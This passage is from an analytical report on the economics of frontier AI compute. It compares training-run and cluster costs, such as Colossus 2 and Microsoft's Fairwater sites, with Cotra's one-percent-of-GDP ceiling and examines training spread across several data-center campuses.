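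Public money is at risk wherever a state-owned fund or company pays. Saudi Arabia's government owns Humain through the Public Investment Fund, so taxes and oil revenue fund whatever Humain does not finance with partners or loans. The public risk from G42 is less clear, because a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family controls the company and its ties to the state make it hard to separate private losses from public ones.

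Paying for a cluster would not give the host full control of it. OpenAI is the planned user of Stargate UAE, and the United States decides which chips G42 may buy. The UAE also had to cut its AI ties with China to get access to them. Unless the rules change, G42 will need American permission again when it replaces the chips.

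## The one-percent ceiling on a training run, and what one run on a cluster costs

The projected price of Colossus 2 in early 2027 is $58 billion. A four-month training run on the whole cluster would cost about $4 billion, or **0.013% of US GDP**. The best-known compute-based forecast of AI progress assumes that spending on one run could rise to 1% of GDP, or $331 billion, before it levels off. That is about 80 times the cost of the four-month run. The gap is smaller if the run is priced at current market rents, and smallest if the company counts the full price of the cluster as the cost of one model.

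### Where the ceiling comes from

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan that she focused on the computation for a single model because it gave her something concrete to put a date on. Transformative AI could come earlier, for example through several specialized models, or later if developers lack the data.

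*Transformative AI and Compute* breaks her calculation into three factors:

affordable computation = spending on the largest run × computation per dollar × algorithmic progress

The ceiling applies only to the first factor, spending. Cotra assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years, or grow 41% a year. Once spending reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, it could grow only as fast as that economy, about 3% a year, but chips and algorithms would keep improving. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and algorithms halve the computation required every three, the effective computation developers can afford grows 2.35-fold a year below the ceiling and 1.7-fold at it.

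Some limit is necessary because costs that grow fast enough eventually exceed any budget. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, warned that the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost more than the entire US GDP by around the mid-2030s, according to Fortune (2024). He thought the capabilities would have to be "quite good" before anyone spent even 1% of GDP.

Cotra's reasoning about the years before the ceiling started from what companies could pay. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes the relevant passages:

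- The largest technology companies each held $50 billion to over $100 billion in cash, and their market value was about ten times their cash.
- A company might borrow 10–50% of its market value for a project this promising, which would add $100–500 billion.
- An AI company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one project by about 2040.
- The whole project, including staff, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for the final run. That leaves about $100 billion for the run.

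Spending would have to double every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. Cotra rounded this to two years. On these assumptions, spending would reach the ceiling in the early to mid-2040s.

Budgets have grown faster than she expected. Stargate's planned $500 billion over four years is already in the range she gave for a single project in 2040, although it pays for many sites that will also serve customers. She now appears to have been cautious about how much companies can raise, but they wouldn't necessarily spend it all on one run.

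### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

For the ceiling, Cotra looked at two American government projects: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Her figures divide each project's total cost over several years by one year's GDP, so comparing them with annual spending requires dividing them by the number of years.

The last row of the table comes from TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS*, which cites Reuters.

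| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total, as a share of one year's GDP | 1.7% over five years | 3.6% over the four peak years |
| Average per year | 0.34% | 0.9% |
| The same total share of today's US GDP | $560 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Cost of the project in today's dollars | About $36 billion | $250–300 billion |

The last two rows differ so much because the economy has grown far more than prices have. Colossus 2, at about $47 billion, has already cost more than the Manhattan Project did when adjusted for inflation, but its cost as a share of GDP is about a twelfth as large.

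Another option is to compare spending with each project's peak year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* defines a "Manhattan Project for AI" partly by whether investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to either project's at its peak. The peak-year share must be at least as high as the average, so it was at least 0.34% for the Manhattan Project and 0.9% for Apollo.

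The 1% ceiling covers only the computation for the final training run. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as that run, a run at the ceiling implies a project costing 2–10% of one year's GDP. The low end is close to the Manhattan Project's total of 1.7%, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's 3.6%. The precedents therefore support a ceiling of this size only if the final run takes a large part of the project's budget.

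What the 1% covers is also somewhat ambiguous. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes spending up to 1% of GDP a year for up to five years, which could add up to 5%. Cotra's report, as quoted by Hadshar, refers to about 1% in total for the computation in a single training run. The comparisons below use the single-run figure.

The ceiling could be higher than the precedents suggest, one reason being that AI could earn money. The government did not expect revenue from the atomic bomb or the Moon landings, whereas a company could recover the cost of a very capable model from its customers. However, a company must first persuade lenders and shareholders to fund the project, while a government can raise taxes to pay even for one that fails.

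### What forecasters expected instead

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) expected far less spending. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Just over 30 of the superforecasters answered the question about the largest AI experiment.

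| | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time afterwards | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years |

At the superforecasters' rate, the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. Even if the economy stopped growing, the cost would not reach the ceiling of one percent of GDP until the 2130s.

The two sides disagreed partly because they started from different figures. Many tournament forecasters took current costs and applied a modest multiplier, and some observed that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. They also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models. Cotra started from what companies could afford and worked backwards.

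Cotra's model gives a 46% probability that the computation for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050. When Hadshar substituted the superforecasters' medians for chip prices, spending and algorithms, the probability fell to about 20%. Spending growth was the largest single cause of the drop.

So far the superforecasters have been less accurate than Cotra. OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). That sum covers more than one run, so it isn't directly comparable with either forecast, but it is 14 times the superforecasters' figure and half of Cotra's. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and projected that it would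 exceed $1 billion by 2027, slightly later than Cotra assumed.

If a run cost $1 billion in 2027 and the 2.4-fold growth continued, a run would reach $331 billion in late 2033. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used Cotra's threshold, $233 billion at 2021 GDP, and forecast a later crossing, in 2040. The past trend left that date very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

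*What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports, citing an analysis by a critic named Crox, that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective computation. But the review describes willingness to spend as the money companies put into chips and data centers. That is closer to the cost of a cluster than to the cost of a training run, and the two costs can differ more than tenfold.

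### How Cotra prices computation

Cotra used rental prices to estimate the cost of a run, which affects whether a cluster's purchase price can be compared with the ceiling. Hadshar quotes a 2022 update in which Cotra explains that her original forecast assumed that renting a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2018, cost about $1 an hour. She also assumed that a run would achieve about a third of the chip's theoretical speed.

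A developer who rents computers pays for the hours the run takes. The rent covers a share of the cost of the hardware and buildings, plus electricity, maintenance and the owner's profit. Cotra's ceiling therefore limits the cost of *using* computers for one run, so the run share is the right measure to compare with it.

In the same update, Cotra listed reasons her price for computation had been too high. The A100, which replaced the V100, was 2 to 3 times more powerful per dollar, large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's speed instead of a third. Together these changes would make computation 6 to 13 times cheaper. A given budget would buy more computation, but the ceiling in dollars would stay the same.

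### The cost of one run

The cost of a run can be estimated from the price of the cluster:

run cost = capital cost × fraction of the cluster used × (run length / hardware life) + electricity + staff

For the $58 billion cluster, the example assumes that the run uses all of it for four months and that the hardware lasts five years, or 60 months. The share of the capital cost is

$58 billion × 1 × (4 / 60) = $3.87 billion

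Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's model of annual costs. At that rate, four months at 1,531 MW would cost $0.31 billion, which brings the total to $4.2 billion, or 0.013% of GDP, compared with 0.012% without electricity.

Staff costs are harder to assign to one run because the same researchers work on experiments and other models. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI estimated that staff made up 29–49% of total development cost, compared with 47–67% for hardware. At the same ratios, staff would add $1.7 billion to $4.0 billion here. The real addition is probably smaller, since companies have expanded their clusters much faster than their research teams. Cotra's ceiling covers only computation, so the comparable figure is $4.2 billion, which excludes staff.

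Adding a return for investors and assuming the buildings last longer than the chips hardly changes the result. Epoch AI does both, and at its annual cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, four months would cost $4.3 billion.

Rental prices give a higher figure. Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a run in much the same way as Cotra:

cost = operations / (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

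The first part, which converts the size of the run into hours of chip time, is unnecessary when the cluster and run length are known. The $58 billion cluster would have 1.82 million H100-equivalents, so a four-month run (about 2,920 hours) would take 5.3 billion H100-hours. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At those prices, the run would cost $8–16 billion, or 0.024–0.048% of GDP. This estimate may be too high for a cluster of newer chips, which provide the same computation for less money.

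Current contracts at Colossus are even more expensive. Google's contract comes to about $8,400 a month per chip. If the chips are GB300s, the $58 billion cluster would hold about 670,000 of the same chip, and renting them all for four months at that rate would cost $22 billion, or 0.068% of GDP. Renting them for a year would cost $67 billion, more than the cluster itself. This price reflects a shortage. A developer planning a run of this size would normally build a cluster or negotiate a long contract instead.

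The run costs about $4 billion for a company that owns the cluster and can use it for other work afterwards. A customer without a cluster might pay about $22 billion today, only a fifteenth of the ceiling.

### What a one-percent run would require

The formula also shows how expensive a cluster would have to be for one run to reach the ceiling. Without electricity and staff, and with the run length and hardware life in months,

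cluster price = $331 billion × hardware life / (run length × fraction used)

A four-month run uses one-fifteenth of the life of a cluster that lasts five years. If a run on the whole cluster cost $331 billion, or 1% of US GDP, the cluster would cost about $5 trillion, or 15% of GDP. If the run lasted a full year for the same cost, the cluster would cost about $1.7 trillion, or 5% of GDP. Including electricity in the cost of the run would lower both cluster prices by about 7%.

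At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, $5 trillion would buy about 130 GW of IT power. Epoch AI expects all AI data centers in the United States to need 20–30 GW by late 2027. Building the cluster over five years would cost 3% of GDP a year, not far below the 3.6% that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for the entire American buildout. A country could in principle spend that much on AI, but it would have to put nearly all the money into machines that could work on the same training run.

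The next table shows the results of changing one or more assumptions at a time. The run costs are for the $58 billion cluster and exclude electricity and staff.

| Hardware life | Run length | Fraction used | Run cost | Share of GDP | Cluster needed for a 1% run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 months | All | $3.9 billion | 0.012% | $5.0 trillion (15% of GDP) |
| 6 years | 4 months | All | $3.2 billion | 0.010% | $6.0 trillion (18%) |
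| 3 years | 4 months | All | $6.4 billion | 0.019% | $3.0 trillion (9%) |
| 5 years | 4 months | Half | $1.9 billion | 0.006% | $9.9 trillion (30%) |
| 5 years | 12 months | All | $11.6 billion | 0.035% | $1.7 trillion (5%) |
| 3 years | 12 months | All | $19.3 billion | 0.058% | $1.0 trillion (3%) |

Run length has the largest effect in the table, and a year is a generous assumption because there are good reasons to keep runs short. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods, so a long run risks finishing behind a shorter one that began later. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* also considers that a researcher who waits might secure a larger budget. One XPT team's summary reported general agreement that experiments lasting more than a few months are unwise.

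The fraction of a cluster that one run uses is less certain. Epoch AI notes that companies can divide a data center among users or run many jobs on it at once, and Colossus 2 already has several tenants. But xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and at the usual growth of about fivefold a year, Epoch AI expected the largest run to need around 2.5 million by late 2027, more than the whole $58 billion cluster would have. At the same price per H100-equivalent, 2.5 million would cost about $80 billion, and a four-month run on them would cost $5.3 billion, or 0.016% of GDP. A company might also spread a run over several sites, which would change the cost of the largest single cluster more than the cost of the run.

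### Charging the whole cluster to one model

Some analysts would object that these calculations understate what a model costs. *Report on frontier model training* (2023) defines the cost of a frontier model as the money a company has to spend to create it, including the full price of the hardware and up to a year of salaries, electricity and other running costs. GPT-4 cost about $500 million by this method, while renting the same hardware for the final run would have cost about $60 million.

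The main argument is that a developer who rents chips at the lowest rates to train one model has in effect bought them, even if the run takes only a few months. Those rates are available only to developers who commit to several years, which is nearly the whole useful life of the chips. The report compares this with a mortgage. After a short rental, the owner gets back chips that are worth nearly as much as before, but after several years they are worth little.

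Reported spending gives this some support, because the sums are much closer to the price of a cluster than to the rent for one run. In 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff. Anthropic reportedly told investors that its next model would cost $1 billion, for about as much computation as GPT-4 used.

But they don't show that the final run used all that money. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If the final run on the $58 billion cluster were also 9.6–22.6% of the total, spending on computation, including the final run, would be $18–43 billion,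 or 0.06–0.13% of GDP.

Cotra's one-percent ceiling covers only the final training run, while that total also includes experiments. She assumed that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, so the matching limit for the project is 2–10% of GDP. Comparing the total with the one-percent ceiling would make the gap look smaller than it is.

The mortgage comparison also has a weakness. Someone with a mortgage can use the house for the whole term, and a developer with a five-year commitment can use the chips for the 56 months after a four-month run. How much of the commitment to count as the first model's cost depends on what that later use is worth. If the company can train new models on the chips or rent them out, most of the cost belongs to that later work. But the first model's cost is the full purchase price if the company built the cluster only for that model and nobody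 wants the machines afterwards.

The chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4, most likely A100s, kept much of their value. They still rented well in 2026, though perhaps only because of the shortage. In hindsight, charging the whole purchase to GPT-4 therefore seems to overstate what the model cost. The same applies to Colossus for now, since customers are paying rents that could cover its cost within a year or so.

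The method is more useful for working out how much money a company must raise before it can train a frontier model. For a lender or shareholder, the $58 billion matters more than the $4 billion.

### If chips lose their value faster

A less extreme objection is that the accounts spread the cost too evenly. Companies usually write off a chip by the same amount each year, but its market value may fall fastest at the start, when the next generation appears. A four-month run on new chips would then use up more of their value than the 4/60 counted under an even five-year write-off.

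Suppose the hardware loses half its value in the first year. After four months it has lost

1 − 0.5^(4/12) = 21%

Hardware makes up about $40 billion of the $58 billion, so the loss would be $8.2 billion. The cost of the buildings and other equipment, spread over 20 years, adds $0.3 billion, and electricity adds another $0.3 billion. The run would cost $8.8 billion, about twice the original estimate. This assumption is pessimistic while four-year-old chips still rent at good prices, but it could become realistic if the shortage ended.

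The table shows how close each method brings the same four-month run to the ceiling.

| Method | Cost | Share of GDP | Ceiling divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal write-off over five years, with electricity | $4.2 billion | 0.013% | 79 |
| Hardware loses half its value in a year, with electricity | $8.8 billion | 0.027% | 38 |
| Denain and Wu's rental prices | $8–16 billion | 0.024–0.048% | 21–41 |
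| Google's rate at Colossus | $22 billion | 0.068% | 15 |
| Whole cluster, plus a year's electricity | $59 billion | 0.18% | 5.6 |

Charging the whole cluster to one model removes most of the gap, but the ceiling is still more than five times the cluster's cost. Counted this way, a company would reach the ceiling with a cluster costing about $325 billion. If it counted only the value used up in four months, the cluster would have to cost $5 trillion.

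## Training runs spread over several campuses

A training run can span more than one campus. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, so that both can be used to train the same model. Together the two sites cost about $38 billion, or **0.12% of US GDP**. If one run uses both, the one-percent ceiling applies to the total it uses up across them. In that case, the price of a single campus does not measure or cap the cost of the run.

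### Why a company would split a run

The main reason to spread a training run over several campuses is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that requests to connect 200 MW or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. It also cites John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, who said some sites could readily support 1 GW but 5 GW would "take some work". Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers, because one that went bankrupt would be easier to replace.

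Epoch AI looked for gas power plants with spare capacity to see whether smaller sites could add up to a very large training run. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, had 779 MW. But 23 plants in the eastern United States, each with at least 300 MW to spare, could together supply a run that needs 10 GW of facility power.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the same reason for building the second Fairwater site so far from the first: the availability of land and power now makes it necessary to spread the work.

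Training on a single campus is still simpler. Long-distance links can fail, the software becomes more complicated, and the builder needs permits in several places. Researchers might invent a training method that needs more communication than links between distant sites can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and split runs only when they have no better option.

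### Exchanging gradients at every step

The most direct method is synchronous data-parallel training. Every site holds a complete copy of the model, and each training step works as follows:

1. Each site processes a different part of a batch of training data, in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. It calculates a gradient, which has one number for each parameter of the model. The number shows how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors.
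3. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them.
4. Every site makes the same change to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

Only the gradients have to travel between campuses during a training step. Chips also exchange intermediate results while they calculate, but that traffic is so frequent that it has to stay within a site.

The chips at each site first add up their gradients locally, which keeps traffic between sites low. Each chip ends up with the total for a small part of the model, exchanges that total with the other site, and then shares the result with the chips at its own site. Nvidia used this method to train a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half near Chicago and half in Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The training ran at over 96% of the speed that the same number of GPUs reached in one data center. This is good evidence that the distance is manageable,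 although the test used less than 1% as many GPUs as a large cluster has today.

For a larger model, the question is how much data the link can carry. A model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, has a gradient of

2 trillion × 2 bytes = 4 terabytes = 32 terabits

Sending the gradient one way over a link that carries 100 terabits per second (Tbps) takes 32 / 100 = 0.32 seconds. Two sites can send in both directions at once, so the exchange takes about the same time. Light needs about 5 microseconds per kilometre in fiber, so a distance of 700 miles adds only roughly 6 milliseconds.

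Whether 0.32 seconds is a long time depends on the length of a training step:

step length = length of the run × batch size / total training data

Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run lasts 100 days and uses 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion, so each step takes about 4.8 seconds. Larger batches would allow longer steps, but beyond a certain size they hardly improve the model's progress per step. With five-second steps, a 0.32-second exchange of gradients would make a 100-day run about six days longer if the chips did nothing else meanwhile. The same exchange would lengthen the run by up to a third if steps took only one second. In practice the delay can be smaller, because chips can send the gradients for some layers while still calculating the others.

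The table shows how long the 4 terabytes would take over other links.

| Link | Capacity | Time for 4 TB | Compared with a 5-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 0.01 Tbps | 53 minutes | 640 times as long |
| Link in the example | 100 Tbps | 0.32 seconds | 6% |
| WhiteFiber's test over 83 km | 111 Tbps | 0.29 seconds | 6% |
| MAREA transatlantic cable | 200 Tbps | 0.16 seconds | 3% |
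| Epoch AI's hypothetical network | 6,000 Tbps | 0.005 seconds | 0.1% |
| Meta's links between regions | 16,000–48,000 Tbps | 0.001–0.002 seconds | Under 0.1% |

WhiteFiber (2026) published its own test results and had not yet put the link into commercial service. The last row comes from Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), which describes the network that connects Meta's data center regions into large clusters. A 100 Tbps link is therefore modest for the largest companies.

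Fast links also cost little compared with the data centers they connect. Epoch AI estimates that a 4,800 km network joining 23 sites would cost $410 million, while the data centers would cost about $240 billion, including chips. The network would carry the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 0.22 seconds.

### Exchanging updates rarely

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets the sites train separately for many steps between exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data. After a fixed number of steps, it calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes and use the result like a gradient to update the shared model. If they exchange every 24 steps instead of every step, they send one twenty-fourth as much data.

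The original DiLoCo sends the whole model's changes in one burst, so the link between sites needs high peak capacity. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. The sites still have to keep pace with each other, and one slow or broken site can delay the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Each group of chips sends fragments of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and returns the result. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that fails can rejoin later with an up-to-date copy of the model.

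The program also waits briefly for slower groups if the network has time to spare. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time when the program waited for every group. When it waited for just one, they worked all the time, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short wait, the score was 37.0 and no chips were idle.

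In most of the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and each group exchanged one per step. For the two-trillion-parameter model, a fragment would be about 167 gigabytes. Sending one in each five-second step would take about 0.27 Tbps in each direction. Synchronous training would need 128 Tbps to finish each exchange in a quarter of a second, or 5% of the step. That is 480 times as much, because the sites would send 24 times as much data in one-twentieth of the time.

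The method has worked across real distances, but only for small models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over the same kind of connection. In other experiments, models trained this way scored an average of 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. No public evidence shows that the method maintains this quality for a two-trillion-parameter model, which is over 160 times larger than Google's 12-billion-parameter model.

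Google's researchers also argue that separate groups cope better with broken chips. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. However, the simulation assumed one failure per chip per year, or every 8,760 hours. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that training at Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio was interrupted only about once every 47,000 GPU-hours. If the two measures are comparable, 1.2 million GPUs at Meta would have as many failures as about 220,000 chips in the simulation. With close to that many simulated chips, the conventional system did useful work 80–88% of the time and eight groups did so 96–98% of the time. That advantage is useful, but too small to be a strong reason to split a run that fits on one campus.

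### Reinforcement learning at a distance

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to spread out. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and the computers that do this never have to exchange gradients:

1. The training site sends a copy of the model to the other sites.
2. Those sites run the model on many tasks, such as programming problems, and score the results.
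3. They send the attempts and scores back.
4. The training site adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely, and later sends out a new copy.

The generating sites can continue with a slightly old copy of the model while they wait for a new one, although attempts from a very old copy are less useful. A billion tokens of attempts take up only 8 gigabytes, at eight bytes per token for the text and related probabilities. The model is a larger load, but sending a new 4-terabyte copy every hour would take about 9 Gbps, less than the capacity of a business internet connection.

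Generating synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, requires even less communication between sites. The generating site receives the model once and then only sends text.

| Method | What travels between sites | How often | Capacity for a two-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | Whole gradient, 4 TB each way | Every step | 128 Tbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | One fragment, 167 GB each way | Every step | 0.27 Tbps |
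| Reinforcement learning | Model one way, attempts and scores the other | Hourly, in this example | 0.009 Tbps |

Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10 GW run to go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, so the part that needs the fastest links could be considerably smaller.

### What companies have done so far

Microsoft has made the strongest public claims about training across campuses. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that the company's Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 and that a dedicated fiber network connects it to the Wisconsin site. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also connects older supercomputers and that Microsoft added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

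In its two announcements, Microsoft did not name any model it had trained across both sites. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said companies would need to train across regions, and added that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". He seems to be describing preparation rather than a finished run.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. Patel saw this spending as a sign that Microsoft had already worked out how to train across data centers. But at Epoch AI's prices, a 6,000 Tbps link between Wisconsin and Atlanta would cost only about $80 million. The deals must cover many other connections, and a cloud company has uses for those besides training.

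Google has more experience, but it is unclear how far apart its sites were. Transformer reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centers but did not disclose how many there were or how far apart. Epoch AI suspects that the chips for Gemini 2.5 were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps on one campus, and estimates that they needed 20–200 MW, which many single sites can supply. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* states that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. But if those campuses are close together, Epoch AI would count them as one data center, so for cost purposes Google's known runs may not have involved more than one cluster.

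The evidence from 2026 still does not settle whether frontier training runs are spread over several campuses. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first phase of Prometheus, a group of connected buildings in New Albany, Ohio. It plans to connect AI clusters in regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* described networks for linking such distant clusters as "(almost) here". OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, according to Oracle. The clearest 2026 example of training across distant regions is Google's test, which used a 12-billion-parameter model that was far from the frontier.

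This is roughly what Epoch AI predicted in 2025. It thought companies probably would not need to split training between sites for two years, because single sites were growing fast enough. It expected that by late 2027 the largest run would need 2.5 million H100-equivalents and the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would have twice that many. It also warned that companies might split runs anyway to use spare power.

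The prediction now looks less secure for the end of that period. Microsoft's timetable puts most of the Wisconsin campus in late 2028 or later. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, but would reach 2.5 million only with SpaceXAI's further expansion in Memphis. Hyperion could have about 4 million, but not before early 2028. If runs keep growing at the usual rate and the Memphis expansion is late, the largest run could need more computing power than any one site has for some months around the end of 2027. Its developer could then split the run across several sites or train for longer on one.

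### The cost of the linked sites

Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power. At Epoch's usual estimate of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, the site cost about $24 billion, considerably more than the existing part of the Wisconsin campus.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin, now | 369 MW | 446,000 | $14.0 billion | 0.042% |
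| Fairwater Atlanta, now | 636 MW | 769,000 | $24.1 billion | 0.073% |
| Both, now | 1,005 MW | 1,215,000 | $38.1 billion | 0.115% |
| Both, after Wisconsin's planned expansion | 2,899 MW | – | $110 billion | 0.33% |

Colossus 2 currently has more computing capacity on one site than Microsoft's two linked Fairwater sites have together, and it cost more. The expansion in Wisconsin would give Microsoft the larger machine if Colossus 2 did not grow as well.

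The cost of a run that uses several sites is the sum of its costs at each one. If a run used all of both Fairwater sites for four months and the hardware lasted five years, the run's share of the capital cost would be $2.5 billion, or 0.008% of GDP. If it used all of Atlanta for four months but half of Wisconsin for two months, the cost would fall to $1.8 billion. Microsoft also uses the sites for OpenAI's work and its own Copilot products, so a run may well get only part of each.

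When a training run is spread over many sites, the cost of one site is a poor guide to the total. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes splitting a 10 GW run into ten blocks of about a gigawatt. If each site had 1 GW of IT power, it would cost 0.11% of GDP, far below the one-percent mark, but the ten together would cost $379 billion, or 1.15%. A four-month run on all ten would use up $25 billion of that, or 0.08% of GDP.

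With linked sites, a four-month training run at the ceiling would not need a single 130 GW campus. That removes a physical obstacle to very expensive runs, but the sites would still cost about $5 trillion in total.

### Whether a "run" still has clear edges

Microsoft now describes training as a range of separate jobs, including pretraining (the initial training on a very large amount of data), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Lee and colleagues likewise report separate results for the pretraining and reinforcement-learning runs of Muse Wonder. Each job can use different sites at different times, and several models can share the results. When Cotra published her forecast in 2020, it was natural to think of training as one long computation that produced a finished model. Now a limit on the cost of "one run" could mean quite different things.

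As an invented example, suppose a company's computing costs are $4 billion for pretraining, $1 billion for generating synthetic pretraining data, and $3 billion for reinforcement learning. The company then uses the same pretrained model as the starting point for a second product.

| What counts as the run | Cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest job | $4 billion | 0.012% |
| All computing that went into the first product | $8 billion | 0.024% |
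| The same, with pretraining and its data divided between two products | $5.5 billion | 0.017% |

Counting only the largest job makes the ceiling easy to avoid. A company could spend 2% of GDP on one model without exceeding the ceiling, by putting 1% into pretraining and 1% into reinforcement learning. The second row is closer to Cotra's reasoning, which was about a single model, and the number of jobs makes little difference to the investor who pays for that model.

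That definition also doesn't settle everything about what to count. An older model may have written the synthetic data, and including the cost of training that model would mean including the cost of every earlier generation too. It makes more sense to count only the work done to generate the data. Failed experiments should also be left out, because Cotra treated them as part of the wider project.

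For a ceiling based on what companies can afford, the full $8 billion is the better number, because the company had to pay for all of the pretraining before it could release either product. Dividing shared costs, as in the third row, is reasonable for judging whether a product was profitable.

The ceiling can therefore still apply to the computing that went directly into one model, wherever and whenever it took place. Outsiders will find this harder to measure, since companies rarely disclose how they divide their sites among jobs. In the example, the choice of definition changes the cost by a factor of two. If spending on the largest runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, that twofold difference would move the date at which they reach the ceiling by about nine and a half months. Comparing the cost of the whole project with the same 1% of GDP would move the date by more than two and a half years,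 if the project costs ten times as much as the run, the top of Cotra's range.

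## The first cluster that could cost one percent of US GDP

A cluster that costs $331 billion, or one percent of US GDP, would have about 7–9 GW of IT power, 5.5 to 7 times what Colossus 2 has now. If the record size for a single site keeps growing as fast as it has since mid-2024, a cluster will get that big in the first half of 2029. The sites that companies are building suggest 2031 or later.

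The closest candidate is the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has agreed to lease 8 GW of IT power. Estimates of its cost range from $304 billion to about $500 billion, or 0.9–1.5% of today's US GDP. But the full campus is not due until 2032, when one percent of GDP will be a larger sum.

### How large the cluster would have to be

At Epoch AI's price, the required size is

$331 billion / $38 billion per GW = 8.7 GW

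At $48 billion per gigawatt, the more realistic price for a site full of Vera Rubin chips, a 6.9 GW cluster would cost one percent of US GDP. If later chips raised the price to $60 billion per gigawatt, the top of Nvidia's 2025 range, a 5.5 GW cluster would cost that much. Even at that price, the full 5 GW plan for Hyperion, which has a reported cost of $200 billion, would cost less than one percent of GDP.

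As GDP grows, a builder who takes longer has to build a larger cluster for it to cost one percent of GDP. If current-dollar GDP grows 5% a year, one percent of it will be about $365 billion at the end of 2028 and $443 billion at the end of 2032. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, a cluster would need 9.6 GW to cost that much in 2028 and 11.7 GW in 2032.

### What the trend predicts

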